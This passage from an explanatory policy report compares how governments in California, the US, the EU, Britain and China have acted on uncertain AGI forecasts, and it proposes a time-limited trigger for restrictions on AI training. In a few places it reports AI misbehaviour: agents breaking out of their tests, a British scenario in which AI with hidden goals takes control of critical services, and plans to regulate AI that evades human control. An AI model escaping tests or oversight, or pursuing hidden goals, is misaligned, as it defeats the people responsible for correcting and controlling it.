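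| **Owner** | The head of the national AI testing institute publishes the result within seven days. Neither the developer nor the minister can delay it. |
| **Prepared response** | For 90 days, the developer may not start a training run larger than its largest so far. The institute tests its newest internal models and advises the minister. |
| **End** | The restriction lapses after 90 days. The minister can renew it once, with published reasons, and only the legislature can extend it further. |

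The legislature would have to pass this before the threshold is reached, and the institute would need trained assessors with access to the companies. Without them, the trigger would be only a statement of concern. The last row prevents the restriction from becoming permanent by default, which would destroy most of its value, as the $100 billion example showed.

The threshold is a judgement. METR's estimate of 2 came with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3. If an estimate of 3 were equally uncertain, the true figure could be anywhere from about 2 to 4.5, so the rule might take effect too early or far too late. A lower threshold would catch a real acceleration sooner but cause more false alarms. Because the response lasts only 90 days, a false alarm would do much less harm than it would under a permanent ban, which is a good reason to set the threshold fairly low.

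Speed is a bigger problem, because METR's assessment took eleven weeks. Before anyone published a figure, a developer working at three times its old pace would make as much progress as it used to make in 33 weeks. The assessors would therefore have to work inside the companies permanently and check simpler signs every week, such as internal test scores and how much research the AI systems are doing. If those signs rose sharply, the institute could begin a full assessment at once instead of waiting for the next quarter.

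NIH had a standing committee that could recommend changes at any time, and the Montreal Protocol had fixed dates for review. Neither relied on an automatic trigger. For AI, governments should have both scheduled reviews and automatic triggers, because a review can pick up problems that nobody thought to measure, and a trigger allows action when waiting for the next review would take too long.

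## Judging what governments have done about AI

Governments have made several large decisions about advanced AI, and an adviser can ask the same four questions about each. Which forecast did the government rely on? Was it more worried about acting too late or too early? Can it change the decision? What would lead it to do so?

| Decision | Forecast behind it | Error it guarded against | Can it be changed? | What would change it? |
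|---|---|---|---|---|
| California vetoes SB 1047, 2024 | None stated | Overreaction | Yes, by a new bill | Advice from an expert group |
| California passes SB 53, 2025 | None, since its advisers found experts split | Underreaction | Only by the legislature | A state agency's yearly report |
| US action plan, 2025 | No date for AGI | Overreaction | Yes, by the President | Not stated |
| US restricts two Anthropic models, June 2026 | Not public | Underreaction | Yes, it ended after 19 days | Not public |
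| EU postpones part of its AI Act, 2025–26 | None | Overreaction | Only by new legislation | Not stated |
| British cyber measures, October 2026 | Warnings from AI companies and their staff | Underreaction | Yes, since many are still proposals | Not stated |

None of these decisions came with a published probability that AGI would arrive by a given year. Rivalry with other countries, recent incidents or the interests of AI companies may explain some of them better than any forecast. But such explanations are usually inferred, whereas stated reasons are at least on the record.

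### California's veto

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm and created a state board to oversee them. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, supported the bill. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed it, as did Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047 that aims to prevent AI*.

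LeCun opposed the bill because he thought the danger was largely imaginary, while Li argued mainly that the bill would hurt universities, small companies and developers who share their models openly. In terms of the threshold rule, LeCun disputed the probability of harm, and Li disputed the cost of the measure. Better forecasts might have changed LeCun's mind, but Li could have kept her objection even if she had accepted Bengio's view of the risk.

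Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with the bill's supporters that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also thought it too strict, because it would apply the same standards to a large model's most basic uses as to its risky ones. He wanted any solution to draw on "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He therefore vetoed the bill partly because he wanted a forecast, not because he had one that predicted slow progress.

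Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied in a California State Senate press release that the bill rested on evidence and that leading AI researchers had helped write it. He complained that the governor had called it both too weak and too strong, but a rule that covers the wrong models can be both. DeepSeek's cheap model soon gave some support to Newsom's point about cost, though an adjustable threshold would have addressed it.

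Industry interests may also have influenced the veto. Newsom noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and Google thanked him for his decision, as reported in Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). This is weak evidence of motive, and Newsom had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the previous month, although those dealt with specific, known risks.

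### The experts Newsom asked

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced that Li and other experts would help produce the analysis he wanted. Li led the group with Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li was a known opponent of the bill, so choosing her invited the same complaint people made about Team B. But the group published a draft in March 2025 and sent it to outside reviewers with very different views, including Bengio and the economic sceptic Arvind Narayanan.

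In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote that experts disagreed about whether AI would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, and that there was partial evidence for all three views. The group did not give Newsom a forecast. Some experts thought serious harm from dangers such as AI-assisted biological attacks was decades away, and others thought it could come within months.

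The evidence had changed a good deal in the nine months since the veto. OpenAI had stated in April 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. One of them, o3, outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test. Google had reported that a model had passed its early warning level for cyberattacks. According to Bommasani and colleagues, evidence about biological and other weapons had grown even between their March draft and the final version in June. Newsom's delay did allow time for more information to emerge, but most of it came from the companies' own tests, which no law required them to publish.

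To advise on what to do in the meantime, the group turned to history. It studied three cases at length:

- **Internet security.** Researchers had warned about weak computer security since the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student's program, the Morris worm, got out of control and infected 5–10% of all connected machines within a day. By then the network's basic design was hard to change, and many of the weaknesses remained.
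- **Tobacco.** Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s. The companies' own research confirmed it, but they paid for public statements that stressed doubt. The first American warning label, in 1966, was a single mild line.
- **Energy.** Oil companies had good forecasts of global warming decades ago. ExxonMobil's projections were 63–83% accurate, while the company told the public that the science was uncertain.

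It also gave pesticide controls, building codes and seat belts as shorter examples of regulation that worked. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the American government made car makers fit belts from 1968. In 1984, 65% of Americans still opposed laws requiring people to wear them.

All six cases favour regulation. In the first three, governments did too little, and in the other three their rules succeeded. The list leaves out precautions that turned out to be unnecessary, like the 1976 swine flu vaccinations, and expensive preparations for shortages that never came, like the breeder reactor. A legislator who read only these cases would learn almost nothing about overreaction.

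The tobacco and energy cases also differ from AI because those companies' researchers largely knew the answer, and the companies hid it. AI developers hold private evidence too, but they disagree among themselves about what is coming. Bommasani and colleagues explicitly avoid claiming that AI companies have the same motives. The two cases are therefore a good argument for requiring companies to disclose what they know and for checking it independently, but a weaker argument for restricting what they build.

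The group mostly recommended disclosure. It wanted companies to publish more about their safety practices, and it called for legal protection for employees who report dangers, outside testing of models, and a system for reporting harmful incidents. It also advised letting lawmakers change a rule's threshold over time, and base it on a different measure if computing power or cost stopped being a good guide to danger. The group praised Britain's Stern Review of climate change, which compared the cost of inaction, at least 5% of GDP a year, with the cost of reducing emissions, about 1%. The group did not attempt the same comparison for AI.

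### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| **Main duty** | Put safeguards in place against catastrophic harm | Publish a plan for handling catastrophic risk |
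| **Oversight** | A new state board | Risk summaries and incident reports to the state's emergency office |
| **Independent audits** | Every year | None |
| **Employees who report dangers** | Protected | Protected |

California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, according to CalMatters' digest of the bill. They must also update their published plans every year. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out that the law covers a wider range of risks than the bill then before New York's governor, which required harm to be a probable consequence of the developer's actions.

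One version of SB 53 included yearly audits, but only from 2030. According to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly, the new industry of AI auditors needed time to grow. This reasoning about lead time was incomplete, because the committee worked out when auditors would be ready but did not compare that date with any forecast of when they would be needed. Several developers expect AGI before 2030. Lawmakers then removed the audits from the bill.

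SB 53 suits a government whose advisers are split. It places little burden on developers if AI advances slowly, and it produces evidence if AI advances fast. But it is harder to adjust than the expert group wanted. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, an advocacy group that supports stronger regulation, notes that legislators acknowledged in the law that it may go out of date. A state agency must report on this every year but cannot change the law's central definitions itself. The law also gives California little power to stop a developer that follows its published plan, even if the plan is poor.

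### Washington changes direction

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His action plan that July presented AI as a race that the United States had to win, and proposed removing rules that slowed companies down. The plan still included government testing of advanced models for risks to national security. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes the change as a move from prioritising safety to prioritising growth.

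The change of government and rivalry with China, which was a stated reason, explain a reversal on a president's first day more easily than a new forecast can. Some of Trump's advisers did hold a view about timing. David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, wrote in August 2025 that predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had been wrong. But he wrote this after the action plan had come out, so it is better evidence of how the White House defended its policy than of how it chose it. Executive orders are flexible in the sense that they are easy to reverse, but they change when presidents do, and nothing in either policy linked it to evidence about AI.

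Congress took more interest in planning for AGI. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill to create an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee in the Pentagon (U.S. Congress, 2025). That year's defence bill included the proposal under a vaguer name. It required the Secretary of Defense to set up the committee by 1 April 2026 (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*). DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reports that the members were to be senior Pentagon leaders. Lawfare describes their job as forecasting how AI will develop, assessing adversaries' progress and planning for systems such as AGI.

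This measure is cheap and useful whichever forecast is right. The missile gap suggests a problem with its membership, because senior officers would be forecasting a threat that could increase their own budgets. They would also judge both how close AGI is and how close China is to it, so one alarming assumption could easily affect both judgments.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) concluded that the United States had no robust contingency plans for dangerous future AI systems. It reports on a discussion of AGI at the US Capitol in September 2025 among about 80 people from government, universities, companies and other organisations. Participants' timelines varied widely, and the more sceptical forecasts in the debate ran to ten or twenty years. But participants agreed on the value of "no-regrets" steps, such as practising for emergencies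 and building the government's ability to test models. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, paid for the event.

*Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) draws a similar conclusion from 26 crisis games that RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026. In nearly every game, the players, who came from government, business and civil society, warned that AGI could displace workers far faster than existing support could handle. The games were set after AGI had arrived, so they are evidence of how prepared the government is, but not of when it needs to be prepared.

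### The June 2026 interventions

In June 2026 the White House moved back towards oversight. An executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before their release. The order stated that this was not a licence.

On 12 June the Commerce Department went much further, using export controls to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Anthropic had to withdraw both models, and they returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

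The Commerce Department's action shows that a government that has promised not to regulate can still stop a product within days if it already has the legal power. The department used export controls, which restrict who may use a technology and so fit a worry about foreign rivals better than a worry that a model is unsafe for everyone. That is a reason to suspect that rivalry played a large part, but it does not prove it, because officials in a hurry may use the strongest power they have.

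The suspension was at least reversible, since the models were back in 19 days. Nobody outside the government can tell what evidence led to it or what ended it. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. Without published criteria, a developer can't know what would get its next model suspended, and an adviser can't check whether the suspension was an overreaction.

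### The President's autumn

On 2 September, DiMolfetta (2026) reported a survey in which dozens of current and former officials put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10% or more. Nearly half of the respondents had worked for the Defense Department. Twelve days later, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press.

On 29 September, the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with AI companies. The Vice President stressed that the administration preferred to work with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. In early November, Trump told Reuters that he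 did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's bad elements needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

Apart from the "hoax" remark, Trump consistently accepted some precautions in these statements and rejected anything that might endanger the United States' lead. The change between mid-September and early October is harder to explain. Before those weeks, AI agents had broken out of their tests in several incidents, and people who worked at AI companies had issued public warnings. Either could have influenced the White House, but it has published no forecast showing that its expectations changed.

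The new task force is meant to put the accord with six leading developers into practice. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises a similar body for American stockbrokers. A self-regulatory body could update its standards much faster than Congress or California's legislature. But the commission can reject the rules that the stockbrokers' body writes. Without a regulator that had the same power over an AI body, the developers would decide which evidence justified tighter rules on themselves.

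### Europe's one-year forecast

In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, told a conference on the EU's budget that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, but now expected it in 2026. When people asked for the evidence, Commission documents reportedly cited public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia. In November dozens of scientists signed an open letter asking her to retract the claim, which they considered company marketing rather than science.

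The scientists were right about the sources. Two of the three men sell AI models and the third sells the chips that run them, so their agreement was not independent confirmation. Von der Leyen also gave no probability and did not define human reasoning. Despite these poor grounds, her date now looks better than 2050, since the Government Office for Science judged in June 2026 that AI systems already surpassed experts in certain domains.

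She also drew a modest conclusion from it, which was that the EU's next long-term budget should leave room for surprises. That would be sensible even if there were only a small chance of such rapid progress.

The forecast had no visible effect on the EU's best-known AI decision of that year. The AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them because the technical standards that companies needed were late. It wanted the rules to start a set time after the standards were ready, and no later than December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Parliament and the member states preferred certainty and made those deadlines the fixed start dates.

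The Commission's version contained a trigger like those described in the previous section, but it depended on whether the paperwork was ready, not on how capable AI had become. Industry pressure probably mattered too, since dozens of large European companies had asked for a two-year pause that July. Both explanations can be true, because late standards do make a law harder to follow.

The delay mostly affects rules on particular uses of AI, so it does not imply that the EU thinks early AGI is unlikely. The Act's separate duties for developers of the most capable general models had applied since August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them were due to begin in August 2026.

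### Britain's five futures

Britain has published the most careful official treatment of the split among experts. The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, wrote a set of AI scenarios in 2023 with help from more than 70 experts but did not publish them until April 2025. It released a new set in June 2026.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow Burn** | Outperforms people at a minority of mental tasks | Little economic growth from AI, limited job losses |
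| **Open Frontier** | The same | Many countries and companies have strong AI, and misuse spreads |
| **Augmented Growth** | Matches most people at most mental tasks | An economic boom in which people still supervise most work |
| **Transformation Economy** | The same | Large job losses, with most profits going abroad |
| **Take-Off** | Outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks | Systems with hidden goals gain control over critical services |

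The office gives no probabilities. It accepts that AGI might come before 2030 or well after, and advises officials not to fixate on it because AI could transform society sooner. It wants departments to test each policy against all five scenarios to see where it fails.

Scenarios are a good way to stop a department from planning for a single date. But a department cannot use them alone to decide how much to spend, because the threshold rule requires a probability and scenarios don't provide one. Departments may also assume one without noticing. An official who treats the five scenarios as equally likely gives Take-Off a 20% chance by 2030, while the Forecasting Research Institute's experts give AGI about a 20% chance by 2039. None of the scenarios has AI stalling. Even in Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all computer code by 2030.

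According to the office, departments across government used the earlier set of scenarios to test their policies. Its one detailed example is the Department of Health and Social Care, which assumed that AI would be highly capable and examined its plans against only the three faster scenarios. The department reasoned that the important question for health was how Britain would use advanced AI, not whether it would exist.

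The document was designed to keep several forecasts open, but its main published use was to plan for one side of the split. One argument for this is that a stress test should be demanding, and Slow Burn would put less pressure on hospitals. But a health service can also lose money by reorganising around AI that disappoints, and the two scenarios the department dropped could have exposed that risk. The example describes how officials adapted the scenarios and consulted people about them, but does not name a policy that changed.

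By October, ministers' statements were much more confident than the scenarios. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London, the AI minister (Narayan, 2026) referred to crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence". He said that companies and their employees had made extraordinary predictions in recent weeks, and that the government took such warnings extremely seriously. This is unusually direct evidence that developer claims had influenced a government.

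The measures were more cautious than the speech. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes plans to extend two pilots in which AI had helped find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in government systems. Ministers would also explore whether a bill on cyber security should cover AI systems that evade human control, and how companies should report near misses. Better cyber defence is worth having whatever experts forecast about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 even if AI advances slowly, and to $70 billion if it advances rapidly.

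Some politicians think Britain is still doing too little. In *Prepare or decline*, an appeal to the Prime Minister, former technology secretary Kendall (2026) argues that AI has not yet been a top priority for the government and should feature throughout its ten-year plan and next spending review. The plan and the review will be better evidence than speeches of which forecast the government believes.

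### China's published dates

China's official plans set dates for adopting AI, not for inventing AGI. The "AI Plus" policy, which its State Council issued in August 2025, aims for AI agents and devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A government could set those targets whether it expected AGI in 2030 or 2060. Participants at the Capitol meeting also observed that China puts more weight than American companies do on spreading AI through existing industries, and they cautioned against describing the competition as a simple race to AGI.

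Much of American AI policy since 2025 has assumed a race with China. China's published targets give that assumption little support, though China may also have secret plans.

### What forecasters expected governments to do

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast when the United States, Britain or the EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034.

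The US government acted against Anthropic two days after the survey closed. The action did not count because both models were already on sale and the question covered only initial releases. The forecast remains open, but a minister who took it to mean that governments would probably leave AI models alone until 2030 would have been surprised.

The panel's written reasons are more useful than its dates. Panelists who expected early restrictions thought the EU's new enforcement powers, due in August 2026, were the earliest plausible route. The American government acted first, using a law meant for exports. Panelists who expected late restrictions argued that governments usually control how people use a product rather than whether a company may release it, and that voluntary restraint by companies would make state action unnecessary. They were right that the first intervention would come after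 release. But OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 was voluntary only in that the company agreed to a government request, so it will be hard to classify in a forecasting question that separates restraint from restriction.

The same survey casts doubt on treating AGI's arrival date and its danger as separate questions, as the earlier comparison of the two errors did for simplicity. The panel estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

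| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Experts expect rapid AI progress to be more dangerous, partly because it leaves less time to adapt. A government that learns AI is arriving sooner should therefore also raise its estimate of the danger. Both the earlier arrival and the greater danger strengthen the case for precautions.

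Of the 350 foreign policy experts whom the Council on Foreign Relations surveyed in 2026, only 5% expected domestic regulators and courts to keep up with AI by 2035, and 75% expected companies and other non-state groups to gain leverage over governments. One of their main worries was regulatory capture, in which companies come to control the officials who supervise them. How governments adapt falls within these experts' field, so their opinion deserves more weight on this question than on who will be able to build advanced AI.

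More than 70% of them thought a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give a 62% chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. If one happens by then, they see a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. Multiplying the medians gives roughly a 16% chance by 2031 and a 31% chance by 2035, so a government that acts only after such an accident will probably still be waiting in 2035.

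If an accident happens, ministers will have to choose measures within days, and they will probably use the powers and drafts that already exist, as the Commerce Department did in June. Britain's cyber security centre and its AI Security Institute have started to work out how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents. Such an incident could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for.
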